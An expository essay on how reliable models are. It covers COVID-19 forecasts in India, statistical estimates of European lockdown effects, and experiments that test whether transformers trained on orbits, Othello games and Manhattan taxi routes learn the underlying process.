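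Some models did agree with the surveys. In *Modelling the first wave of COVID-19 in India* (2022), Hazra, Pujari, Menon and colleagues estimated that about 35% of Indians had been infected by mid-February 2021. They call this broadly consistent with the surveys, although it is well above the 22% found in December and January. Their model also had to use antibody data. They explain that it cannot separately estimate how many cases and how many deaths went uncounted, because a change in the fatality rate can compensate for either. They therefore compared it with a detailed survey of the state of Karnataka. The agreement is evidence that the model can combine cases, deaths and surveys sensibly, but not that it could have estimated the infected share from cases alone. The 2022 version of SUTRA passed a somewhat more independent check, since it was calibrated to one survey and its estimates then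 agreed very well with two others.

The models still give different estimates of how many infections went undetected. Hazra and colleagues estimate that infections per reported case fell from about 90 at the start of the epidemic to about 20 at the end of the first wave. In SUTRA the ratio is 32 throughout, partly because its authors assume that detection changes little between phases and choose the solution closest to the previous phase's. *Counting the uncounted* (2024) estimates only 4.58 undetected active cases for each detected one in the first wave. If that ratio held for all cases up to December 2020, only about 4% of Indians would have been infected, far fewer than the surveys indicate.

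### The Delta variant

The overestimate of immunity was not the only reason the forecasts failed. The more transmissible Delta variant spread through India in early 2021, and a model fitted to the earlier virus could not have known how fast it would spread. Vidyasagar's lecture gives peak values for $R_0$ of 1.6 in the first wave and 3.8 in the second, which put the herd immunity threshold at 37.5% and about 74%. Multiplying $R_0$ by the share still susceptible gives the number of people each case infects:

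| Share immune | First wave, $R_0 = 1.6$ | Second wave, $R_0 = 3.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 1.25 | 2.96 |
| 35% | 1.04 | 2.47 |
| 60% | 0.64 | 1.52 |

Infections grow when each infected person infects more than one other person on average. If 60% of Indians had really been immune, the old virus would have died out under first-wave conditions, but Delta would still have caused a slower second wave. If only 22% were immune, cases could have risen again even without Delta. These figures are rough because they come from SUTRA's own fits, reflect the restrictions in force at the time, and assume that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else.

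Menon says that no model could have predicted the intensity of the second wave, because mutations are random, and that the sharp rise would probably not have happened without the new variants. But he thinks that the experience of Britain and Brazil should have alerted the modellers, and that the modellers' statements may have created false optimism. Vidyasagar thinks India could have made the second wave less severe but could not have avoided it. He blames complacency in the government and the public, the late start of vaccination, and the lack of capacity to sequence virus samples before March 2021.

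It is unclear how much the forecasts influenced the government. An unnamed official involved in managing the epidemic said that SUTRA's input was important, "but not unique or determining", according to The Hindu's *Government-backed model to predict pandemic rise and ebb lacks foresight*.

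## COVID-19 models and the effect of lockdowns

Antibody surveys eventually showed roughly how many people had caught the virus, but nobody could measure how many would have caught it without government restrictions. In the spring of 2020, most European governments introduced several restrictions within a few weeks and did not assign them at random. Researchers therefore used models to estimate the effects, and models that fitted the same death counts produced very different estimates.

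### Working backwards from deaths

Seth Flaxman and colleagues at Imperial College London published the best-known estimate in *Nature* in June 2020. They used daily deaths in 11 European countries up to early May and the dates of five measures: social distancing advice, isolation of people with symptoms, school closures, bans on public events, and lockdown. Their model calculates backwards from deaths to the transmission that caused them several weeks earlier (NIHR Imperial BRC, *Non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, 2020).

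Let $R_t$ be the average number of people each infected person infects under the conditions of day $t$, and let $x_{i,t}$ be 1 if measure $i$ is in force that day and 0 otherwise. The main equation is

$$R_t = R_0 \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{5} \alpha_i x_{i,t}\Big).$$

Each country has its own $R_0$, the value of $R_t$ before any measure. The effects $\alpha_i$ are the same in every country, except that the published version adds a country-specific effect for the last measure each country introduced. The model calculates daily infections from $R_t$, multiplies them by the fatality rate, and spreads the resulting deaths over the following weeks. Fitting the model means finding the effects whose predicted deaths best match the recorded ones.

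Flaxman and colleagues reported that lockdown reduced transmission by 81% (interval 75% to 87%) and that the other measures did little. An 81% reduction corresponds to $\alpha \approx 1.66$. If $R_0$ is 3.3, this reduction lowers $R_t$ to 0.63, so the epidemic shrinks.

Imperial College London's *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths* estimates that the measures saved about 3.1 million lives. To get this figure, the researchers removed the effects of all the measures from their model and ran it forward. The model gave 3.2 million deaths by 4 May, and they subtracted the roughly 130,000 recorded deaths.

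*Estimating the number of infections and the impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions* (Flaxman, 2020), which introduced the method in March 2020, states that the calculation assumes transmission changes immediately when a measure begins, rather than through gradual changes in behaviour. If people had already started staying at home because the news frightened them, the model would have to attribute the resulting fall in transmission to one of the five measures.

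### Credit for whichever measure came last

Later in 2020, researchers in Sweden reran the original code and published the results in *Nature*. Sweden was the only one of the 11 countries without a lockdown, yet its deaths also fell. To fit this decline, the model estimated that Sweden's ban on public events reduced transmission by 71% (59% to 81%). It estimated that the same ban reduced transmission by an average of less than 2% in the other ten countries. The ban was the last measure Sweden introduced, while in most of the other countries the last measure was lockdown.

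When the researchers changed which Swedish measure came last, the model attributed most of the fall in transmission to whichever one they put last. This is a simpler explanation for the ban's apparent effect than that Swedes might have responded to it unusually strongly. More than one order is defensible because Sweden moved older students online but kept younger children in school, so it is debatable whether it closed its schools. Sweden also banned gatherings of more than 500 people on 12 March and of more than 50 on 29 March, and either date could count as the start of the ban.

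The English measures came so close together that this problem is hard to avoid. *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?* (Wood and Wit, 2021) lists the dates: isolation of people with symptoms on 13 March, advice to work from home on the 16th, closure of schools, pubs and restaurants on the 20th, and lockdown on the 24th. Suppose the closures on the 20th caused the whole fall in transmission, and deaths occur an average of 23 days after infection. A model that places every infection four days later, so that the fall coincides with lockdown, and makes every delay four days shorter, for an average of 19, predicts exactly the same deaths. An error of four days in the assumed delay can therefore lead researchers to attribute the whole fall to the wrong measure.

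Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020) replied to the critics in *Nature* (*Reply to: The effect of interventions on COVID-19*). Their original paper had already conceded that the measures came too close together to identify the individual effect of any of the five except lockdown. That exception is hard to defend, because in Sweden, which had no lockdown, the model estimated an equally large effect for a different measure. The critics also pointed out that the model's intervals narrowed as more deaths were recorded. Narrow intervals don't show that the estimates are accurate, because a misspecified model's intervals also narrow with more data.

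The critics did not dispute that the measures together had reduced the spread of the virus.

### A second Imperial model of the same deaths

Imperial's researchers had built a different model for the American states. It relates $R_t$ to people's movement, measured with Google's location data, and also lets $R_t$ drift from week to week. *Effect Estimates of COVID-19 Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions are Non-Robust and Highly Model-Dependent*, published in 2021, applied this model to the original 11 countries plus Greece, the Netherlands and Portugal.

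The two models predict similar daily deaths but give different paths for $R_t$. In the movement model, British $R_t$ had already dropped from 4.46 to 1.46 (interval 0.89 to 2.20) by the start of lockdown. The movement model scored better on standard measures of predictive fit that penalise flexibility.

| Imperial model | What explains $R_t$ | Estimated effect of lockdown |
|---|---|---|
| First, deaths to 5 May | The five measures | 75% to 87% reduction |
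| First, deaths to 12 July | The measures and their lifting | 52% to 74% reduction |
| Second | Movement | Little or none |
| Third | Movement and the measures | No consistent effect |

With ten more weeks of data, the first model gives an interval for the effect of lockdown that does not overlap the original one. If lockdown had a single fixed effect, as the model assumes, at least one of the two intervals must exclude the true value.

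While reviewing the critics' work, the Imperial team defended the original result with a model that included movement and only one measure, lockdown. In that model, lockdown still clearly reduced transmission. The critics saw no reason to include only one measure, so they added the others to make the third model. In it, a ban on public events appeared beneficial and lockdown did not consistently help.

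The better fit of the movement model is weak evidence that lockdowns did nothing. The model doesn't include lockdowns or other measures, so it can show only whether transmission fell before or after a lockdown began. If transmission fell before, people may have moved less because of earlier measures or because they expected a lockdown. The third model holds movement constant, which removes much of the effect being estimated, because lockdowns work largely by keeping people at home. If a lockdown halved transmission entirely by reducing movement, this model would estimate its effect as zero.

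### Hundreds of variations

*How Robust are the Estimated Effects of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions against COVID-19?* (Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues, 2020) compared eight model structures, including Flaxman's, using data on nine measures in 41 countries. The effects of measures multiply in some models and add up in one. Some models also let transmission vary randomly from day to day.

The models predicted deaths and cases in six held-out countries about equally well. Flaxman and colleagues instead held out the last fourteen days of data in every country. This is a weaker test of which measure worked, because the lockdowns had begun weeks earlier.

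Sharma and colleagues then removed one measure at a time from the data and checked how far the estimates for the others moved. If hiding a known measure changes the other estimates a lot, unrecorded influences such as voluntary caution may be distorting them too. The models differed considerably on this test. The two without random variation in transmission did worse, probably because they must attribute every fall in transmission to some recorded measure. Sharma and colleagues dropped these two, one of which was Flaxman's, and found consistent patterns in the estimates of the remaining six across more than 600 experimental conditions.

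The estimates are consistent partly because the researchers preferred models that gave stable ones. But they also varied the countries, the delays and other inputs, which could have changed the estimates.

Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19*, from largely the same team, estimated these effects on $R_t$ in 41 countries:

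| Measure | Reduction in $R_t$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting gatherings to 10 people | 42% | 17% to 60% |
| Closing schools and universities | 38% | 16% to 54% |
| Closing most nonessential businesses | 27% | −3% to 49% |
| Stay-at-home order, on top of the rest | 13% | −5% to 31% |

The effects multiply, so all four together leave $0.58 \times 0.62 \times 0.73 \times 0.87 \approx 0.23$ of the original transmission, a reduction of 77%. Starting from an $R_0$ of 3.3, the first three alone would bring $R_t$ down to about 0.87, low enough for the epidemic to shrink without a stay-at-home order.

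Brauner and colleagues repeated the analysis under 206 alternative conditions. The estimated effect of a stay-at-home order was below 17.5% in 96% of them, and the estimated effect of closing schools and universities was above 35% in 96%. They could separate the effects of the measures better than Flaxman and colleagues because they had data from more countries, which had introduced the measures in different orders. For an average pair of measures, one was in force without the other on 504 days, summed across countries. They still could not separate the effect of closing schools from that of closing universities, because most countries closed both at almost the same time.

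The 13% for a stay-at-home order and the 81% for lockdown partly answer different questions. Flaxman's "lockdown" includes several restrictions that Brauner and colleagues count separately. Sharma and colleagues also derived what such an estimate means when a measure's true effect depends on the situation. In a simplified version of one model, the best-fitting $\alpha_i$, given the other effects, satisfies

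$$e^{-\alpha_i} = \frac{\text{geometric mean of actual } R_t \text{ on days with measure } i}{\text{geometric mean of } R_t \text{ predicted for those days without it}}.$$

Governments almost never ordered people to stay at home without also closing schools and businesses. So the 13% is the average extra effect of an order when most places people might go are already shut. An order on its own could have a much larger effect.

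Running a model under many conditions cannot test an assumption that all the runs share. If people became frightened in the same week that schools closed, the estimated effect of the closures would include some of the effect of fear in every run. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that closing schools may have worked partly by signalling how serious the epidemic was. Sharma and colleagues advise against treating the estimated effects as causal.

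The estimate of the combined reduction in $R$ is much more reliable than the estimates for individual measures, because it depends almost entirely on how fast infections grew before the measures and shrank after them. Suppose each person infects others exactly $T$ days after catching the virus, so that $R = e^{rT}$ when infections grow at rate $r$ per day. If $r$ goes from 0.2 to −0.05, $R$ falls by 71% when $T = 5$ and by 80% when $T = 6.5$. This calculation requires no assumption about which measures caused the fall, or whether any of them did.

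### England before its lockdowns

Imperial also built a detailed model of England, with 684 compartments per region for people of different ages and stages of illness. The fitted model implied that only full lockdowns had brought $R_t$ below 1, and that $R_t$ was far above 1 just before the first lockdown. Wood and Wit rebuilt the model to see what these conclusions depended on.

The original model represents transmission over time as a line made of straight segments, which can bend only at 12 chosen dates, mostly those of policy changes. Wood and Wit replaced the line with a smooth curve whose shape depends much more on the data. With this change and a corrected treatment of the hospital data, the estimate of $R_t$ on the eve of the first lockdown was about 1.

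Wood and Wit also corrected two delays. Imperial had assumed 4.6 days from infection to symptoms and 4 days from symptoms to hospital. The study cited for the second figure gives 4 days as the median, but the mean is longer because some patients wait much longer than others. Wood and Wit used 5.8 and 6.5 days, which puts the infection behind a hospital admission almost four days earlier on average. With all the corrections, $R_t$ was probably below 1 some days before each of the first two lockdowns.

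Other evidence supports this timing. A random survey asked people with antibodies when their symptoms had started, and Wood and Wit calculate from the answers that $R_t$ fell below 1 four days before the first lockdown. People may misremember dates, but this estimate does not use Imperial's model. Wood also found that infections were probably falling before all three English lockdowns. Imperial's researchers published a revised model in 2021 that put $R_t$ in London below 1 before the first lockdown, though they kept their main conclusions.

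Wood and Wit reject the claim that lockdown was needed to bring $R_t$ below 1, but they do not conclude that it had no effect. In their fit, $R_t$ kept falling after the first lockdown began and rose again well before it ended. They would expect this if lockdown worked, because at first most infected people were at home and infected few others, but later a growing share were key workers, who still met people. They think it is impossible to establish what brought $R_t$ below 1, because policy and behaviour changed so quickly that March.

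They also reject the model's estimates of how many people an earlier lockdown would have saved. The transmission curve combines the effects of restrictions, weather and everything else that changed over time, so the model cannot be used to estimate the effect of changing only the date of the lockdown.

### How many would have died without any measures

The figure of 3.2 million deaths has a similar problem. Imperial's researchers estimated that 12 to 15 million people in the 11 countries, or 3.2% to 4.0% of the population, had been infected by 4 May. Ignoring the delay between infection and death, 130,000 deaths among them imply a fatality rate of about 1%. At that rate, 3.2 million deaths require about 320 million infections, or 85% of the population. People are very unlikely to have kept meeting as usual while nearly everyone around them caught the virus, as the scenario assumes. The 3.1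 million deaths averted are therefore better read as the combined effect of government measures and people's own caution, compared with no reaction at all.

Colombo, Mellor and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory of COVID-19 epidemic in Europe*, changed a different assumption by letting people differ, as Neipel and colleagues did, in how easily they catch the virus or how many others they meet. This variation lowers the herd immunity threshold. Their model fitted the data better than the standard one and predicted deaths 14 days ahead more accurately. Its estimate of deaths without any measures was 262,000. Subtracting the 130,000 recorded deaths leaves about 132,000 averted, less than a twentieth of Imperial's figure.

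Colombo and colleagues inferred that immunity explained most of the slowdown. With a fatality rate of 0.3%, they put the average herd immunity threshold at 15%. But at that fatality rate, the recorded deaths imply that about 12% of people in the 11 countries had been infected, twice what the REACT-2 survey found in England in summer 2020. Large second waves began soon after they posted the preprint that September, though winter weather and new variants contributed to these. The estimate of 132,000 is probably much too low, even though the model behind it had the better fit and forecasts.

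Some researchers avoided epidemic models. A study quoted in *What about that new paper estimating the effects of lockdowns etc?* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, compared eight countries that had ordered people to stay at home and closed businesses with Sweden and South Korea, which had not. Measures were associated with slower case growth in nine of the ten countries, but the study found no clear extra benefit from the stricter ones. This comparison still requires assuming that lighter measures would have worked as well in the eight countries as they did in Sweden or South Korea.

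### Germany's official evaluation

Governments have continued to use such models to judge their own decisions. In 2023, Germany's public health institute published an official evaluation that related $R_t$ in each federal state to 51 variables describing restrictions, along with vaccination and the seasons. The model accounted for 83% of the variation in $R_t$. *Uncertainty and Inconsistency of COVID-19 Non-Pharmaceutical Intervention Effects* (Müller, Padberg and colleagues, 2025) reproduced this result and reanalysed the data with nine statistical methods.

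They found two faults that can exist even when a model explains a high percentage of the variation. First, the official intervals assumed that the model's errors on neighbouring days were independent. The errors came in long runs in the same direction, so the data contained far less information than the same number of days with independent errors would have. Second, many restrictions started and stopped together, which made their separate effects hard to estimate. For some restrictions, this overlap multiplied the variance of the estimated effect by more than 100, and so the standard error by more than 10.

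With more realistic errors, the intervals became much wider. Vaccination and the seasons still had clear effects, but few restrictions did. Restrictions in public spaces had the best-supported effect, but one method estimated even that to be near zero. Some of the other methods attributed part of it to physical distancing, which began at about the same time. Müller and colleagues could not confirm the official claim that stricter versions of a measure worked better.

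The official model also fitted best when it assumed that restrictions took effect one day before they began. Müller and colleagues call this problematic. The dates may be wrong, or people may already have been changing their behaviour before the rules required it.

Müller and colleagues recommend that governments leave enough time before and after each new measure to observe its effect, and include a control group when the expected benefits and harms are roughly equal. For example, if districts drew lots to decide which week to close their schools, researchers could estimate the effect of closing a week earlier by comparing districts, without modeling how frightened people were.

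## Experiments on whether trained networks learn the process behind their data

Researchers can train a neural network on data from a process they know completely and then test whether it has learned that process. This makes neural networks easier to check than the lockdown models, since nobody can rerun the spring of 2020 without restrictions. Most of the networks in these experiments are transformers, the type behind current language models. A transformer takes a sequence of symbols, called tokens, and gives a probability for each possible next token. To do this, it converts the sequence, layer by layer, into long lists of numbers called activations.

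### Two views of what prediction teaches

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Photographs and captions come from the same world, so a network that models either one well enough should represent that world. The paper gives three reasons to expect this convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks rules out more of them. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation. Networks also tend to find simple solutions, and the paper suggests that this tendency grows with size.

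They prove a version of the claim for an idealised world in which each event has exactly one image and one description. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations $a$ and $b$ occurred close together. With enough data, such a network assigns them lists of numbers $f(a)$ and $f(b)$ that satisfy

$$f(a)\cdot f(b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + \text{constant}.$$

The right side is the same for images as for descriptions, so networks trained on either one agree. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real data are not one-to-one, since no photograph conveys a belief in freedom of speech. The formula also depends only on how often things occur together, and the causal hierarchy theorem implies that this rarely determines what causes what. A network could therefore match this ideal representation perfectly and still be wrong about the effects of an action.

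The opposing view is that networks learn many rules that each predict well in some situations but do not together describe the real process. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a version called the fractured entangled representation hypothesis, which holds that ordinary training tends to split a single piece of information into redundant parts and mix them with unrelated functions. The network may still perform its task well, so testing its performance would not reveal the problem.

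### A network trained on planetary orbits

Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits, but Newton's laws also explained the orbits and applied to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learned to predict orbits would also learn Newton's laws. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Its average squared error 100 steps ahead was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets don't move.

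In Newtonian mechanics, everything about a planet's future motion follows from its state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network that has learned this should rely on the state when it learns a new task from a few examples. Their **inductive bias probe** works as follows:

1. Invent a task whose answers depend only on the state.
2. Train the network further on a small set of examples, 100 in this case.
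3. Record its answers for new inputs.
4. Repeat this for many invented tasks, and check whether inputs with similar states tend to get similar answers and inputs with different states different ones.

Many functions of the state fit the examples, so no single set of answers is correct. The probe therefore compares the network's pattern of answers with that of a simple learner given the true state. The orbit network did badly, often giving similar answers for orbits with very different states and different answers for orbits with similar states.

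Vafa and colleagues then trained the network to predict gravitational force. After training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. For a larger test, they used thousands of simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, a method that searches for a short formula to match a set of predictions. Newton's law is $F \propto m_1 m_2/r^2$. Symbolic regression on the network's predictions found a different formula for each of five samples, including $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not involve distance. A simple method that received the true state recovered Newton's law all five times.

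Symbolic regression returns a formula even when the predictions are mostly noise, so the five formulas are weak evidence that the network contains five laws of gravity, though they are good evidence that it extrapolated badly.

The orbits also contain almost no information about a planet's mass, because a light planet and one a thousand times heavier follow almost the same path around the sun. More orbits would not have helped. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by giving the network two true forces from each test orbit, which left only the distance to vary. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which can be inferred from the bodies' motion. The implied law was still wrong, $F \propto m_1/e^{r}$, so this identification problem can't explain the whole failure.

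They ran a smaller test on three general language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions and 10 of its 450 force values, with no hint that the values were forces, and had to predict the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) tested newer models on worlds with invented laws of physics. In the hardest of these worlds, all 60 numerical predictions had the right direction, but 23 of them gave a ratio that follows only from ordinary physics.

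### The same orbits with Kepler's or Newton's quantities

The orbit network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, and before training, the tokens for neighbouring positions were no more alike than any others. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) examined the released network and found that it had only partly learned which tokens lie next to each other. The best linear prediction of a coordinate from its token had an $R^2$ of 0.86. This is too imprecise to calculate distances well, and the force depends on distance.

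Liu and colleagues therefore gave transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the training inputs so that the networks learned to recover from small errors. These networks predicted orbits better than ones that used tokens, but what they learned depended on how many past positions they could use.

| Past positions available | $R^2$ for reading out the force | $R^2$ for reading out the ellipse |
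|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The reason is fairly simple. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, a planet at position $r_i$ with acceleration $a(r_i)$ moves to approximately

$$r_{i+1} \approx 2r_i - r_{i-1} + \Delta t^2\, a(r_i).$$

A network given only two of a planet's positions has to work out the acceleration, while one given 100 can fit an ellipse and continue along it. The two methods predict the same path for a single undisturbed planet, but would give different answers if a rocket pushed the planet off course.

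The networks with long histories predicted better, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. A researcher who chose between these networks by prediction error would have picked one that had learned Kepler's ellipses over one that had learned Newton's forces.

The result does not fully answer Vafa and colleagues. The new simulations have one planet and a fixed sun with the same gravitational strength in every simulation, so the force depends only on the planet's position. Liu and colleagues also looked for the force only in the networks' activations and did not test whether the networks would use it in a new task.

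### Board positions in Othello networks

Better evidence that networks can learn a hidden state comes from the board game Othello, in which players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any opposing discs they enclose. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves to predict legal next moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained a **probe**, a small separate model that predicts what is on each square from the network's activations, and the probe made few errors.

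This result alone does not show that the network works out the board or uses it. Anyone who knows the rules can work out the board by replaying the moves, so activations that only stored the list of moves would contain enough information to recover it. A flexible probe might do the replaying itself, and the network might never use the information. Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations so that the probe's output changed to a different board. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. This intervention shows that the activations the probe reads affect which moves the network predicts.

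A follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), made it less likely that the probe was computing the board state itself instead of reading it from the network. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a simple linear probe is enough if it classifies discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white, and editing the network's activations along the directions the probe uses changes the predicted moves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy using a method that needs no labelled boards.

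Probe scores are still hard to interpret without a comparison. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes measuring how far the score rises from a floor, the accuracy possible from simple inputs alone, towards a ceiling, the accuracy possible from all the inputs:

$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}.$$

When the data changed in one simulated task, a probe's score dropped from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also dropped, from 0.82 to 0.47, and $U$ rose slightly, from 0.78 to 0.82. Someone looking only at the score could have thought the representation had become worse. Garg also revisited four well-known probing studies, including one on Othello, and found that the input text alone largely explained some of their claims but not others. The method does not test whether a network uses what a probe finds.

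Vafa and colleagues applied their inductive bias probe to five kinds of network trained on Othello. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, taught the network some of the labels, and checked whether it gave the same answer for different move orders leading to the same board, and different answers for different boards. On a scale from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect, the transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.70 on the first measure and 0.62 on the second. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so the training did not improve either score.

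However, training helped a lot with a more natural task, identifying which colour had more discs. After the researchers taught the networks to do this, the trained transformer was right 96% of the time and the untrained one 75%. The probe with random labels therefore probably misses some of what the transformer learned about the board.

All five kinds of network were more likely to confuse two boards if the same moves were legal on both. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to reproduce the whole board, the boards it produced often had some wrong squares but the right set of legal moves. We should expect this from training on legal moves, because it rewards a network for the parts of the board that affect the next move. Vafa and colleagues found the same tendency in networks that tracked a position on a short line.

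### Directions through Manhattan

Predicting legal moves can be a very weak test of whether a network has learned a game. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, describe a version of Connect 4 with 1,000 rows, in which a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. They wanted a test that such a program would fail, so they checked whether a network allows the same continuations after two different sequences that lead to the same state.

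Researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for trips through Manhattan. Nearly 100% of the predicted turns were legal, and a probe recovered the current intersection at least 91% of the time. But even the best network passed the continuation test only half the time. When they reconstructed a street map from its routes, the map contained streets in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist.

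Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined this network's activations and reached a different conclusion. They found a direction in the activations for each intersection and could read 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. To test whether the network used these directions, they subtracted the one for the taxi's true position and added the one for another intersection. In 93% of 200 cases, the network's next move was correct from the new position. Without the edit, the next move was never correct from that position, and an edit towards a random intersection worked in 8% of cases.

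Beckmann and colleagues trace the bad routes to the network losing track of its position, even though its map is good. Test trips started a median of 32 moves from their destination, while training trips started about 9 moves away. Late in a long trip, the signal for the current position weakens. Because the directions representing thousands of intersections overlap, the signal for a wrong intersection can then become the strongest. When the researchers kept reinforcing the signal for the correct position, the share of trips without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the share that succeeded despite frequent detours rose from 63% to 72%. Losing track of position therefore explains part of the failure, but more than a quarter of the detour trips still failed.

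Both studies can be right, because the earlier tests show how reliable the network's routes are and the later ones show what the network has learned. But Beckmann and colleagues found the directions by averaging the activations from all visits to each known intersection, so someone without the true map could not have used their method to extract one from the network.

The training routes made a large difference. The table combines results from both studies. In the detour test shown, the researchers replaced 10% of the network's turns with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability.

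| Training routes | Training tokens | Continuation test | Valid trips with detours | Intersections readable with at least 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.12 billion | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Shortest paths with varied street lengths | 1.7 billion | 5% | 4% | 17% |
| Random walks | 4.7 billion | 50% | 100% | 99.6% |

The amount and variety of data both increase down the table, but the middle row helps to separate their effects. That network had 14 times as much data as the first and about 17 times as many parameters, yet did no better on the behavioural tests. The network trained on random walks had less than three times as much data as the middle one and no more parameters, but did far better. Random walks probably helped because they include turns that no sensible driver would make, much as a randomised trial gives some patients treatments that a doctor would not have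 chosen. The same contrast appeared in Othello, where a network trained on random games handled forced moves almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games failed immediately.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

In Othello and on the taxi trips, the sequence determines the hidden state exactly. In a hidden Markov process it usually doesn't. Such a process moves at random between hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each step. The best anyone can do is keep a list $b$ of probabilities for the hidden states and update it by Bayes' rule:

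$$b_{\text{new}} \propto b\,T^{(x)},$$

where each entry of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ is the probability of emitting symbol $x$ while moving from one particular state to another.

With three hidden states, each possible $b$ is a point in a triangle, and for some processes the points form a fractal. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) describes a small transformer trained only on the visible symbols of such a process. A linear projection of its activations reproduced the fractal. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) notes that researchers have found the same structure in recurrent networks, an older design. It attributes the structure to the need to predict the entire future, not just the next symbol. In a process that repeats 0, 0, 1, for example, the next symbol is 0 both after the 1 and after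 the first 0, but the symbol after that is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) objects that these networks had been trained on only one artificial process, and that natural language may work differently. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) answers part of this objection. In its experiments, Qwen3.5-9B, an ordinary language model, received sequences from hidden Markov processes without further training. Linear probes recovered the beliefs well. For all but one type of process, they recovered them more accurately than is possible from the true next-symbol probabilities alone, so the model was tracking more than it needed to predict the next symbol. The sequences were still artificial, and a probe alone does not show that the model uses the beliefs.

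These results concern only hidden states that affect what the network has to predict. If two processes are observationally equivalent, no network could tell from the symbols alone which one produced them.

### Do different networks converge?

Huh and colleagues measured convergence with 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, they found the 10 other images that a vision network represents most similarly, and the 10 other captions that a language model represents most similarly to the image's caption. The score is the average overlap between the two lists, which would be about 0.01 by chance. Better language models scored higher, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. They left open whether this counts as strong agreement.

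Other measures of similarity compare the overall shape of two representations. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that many of these measures rise as networks get wider, even if the networks have nothing in common. Reporting the best match among all pairs of layers also gives deeper networks higher scores. They corrected for both problems by shuffling the captions among the images to see what scores chance would produce. After this correction, the trend in similarity of overall shape largely disappeared, but the overlap between neighbours remained.

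Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found in *Back into Plato's Cave* that this overlap is coarse. Among 1,024 images, a car's nearest neighbours in both networks may just be the other vehicles. Among 15 million, the vision network can find a car in the same pose, while the language model can find a caption about the same make. With the larger set, the overlap for one pair of networks dropped from 0.135 to 0.008, but pairs trained on the same kind of data still agreed. The overlap also stopped rising with more recent language models.

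The newest results support convergence more strongly, but under narrower conditions. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that networks trained separately on images and text reach the same representation, up to a rotation, if both kinds of data show the same world and the training pairs relate the same states of it. A text network with 109 million parameters, trained by this method on text from 940 million web images, scored 0.184, while Qwen2.5-72B, which is over 600 times larger, scored 0.154.

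*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that a word's direction in a text-only model, after a rotation, can change which object a vision–language model identifies in part of an image. This is stronger evidence of a shared structure than similarity scores because it comes from an intervention, although a vision–language model has also learned from text.

Even complete convergence would not show that the shared representation is correct. In the Gaussian example with a hidden common cause, any number of analysts could fit a straight line to the observed data and agree on an effect of 0.5, even though the true effect is zero.

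### More data, larger networks or different training

Across these experiments, changing the kind of data or the training task usually helped more than adding data of the same kind or enlarging the network. Liu and colleagues measured this for the map of positions that the orbit network had failed to learn. In small networks trained on simple waves, with $D$ training tokens and $V$ possible positions, the error in the map followed

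$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}.$$

More data improved the map, but doubling the number of positions meant that an equally good map required about 2.2 times as much data. With the orbit study's 7,000 positions, the gains slowed markedly as the data approached 100 million tokens. Reducing the number of positions to 128 greatly improved the map, but representing each position with more than about eight numbers hardly helped.

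The training task matters for the taxi routes too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) adds a second training task, predicting the network's own next activations. Beckmann and colleagues compared two networks of the same size and found that the one trained this way encoded 95% of the tested street connections, while the one with ordinary training encoded 82%. Both produced fewer illegal routes than the original random-walk network, despite having far fewer parameters.

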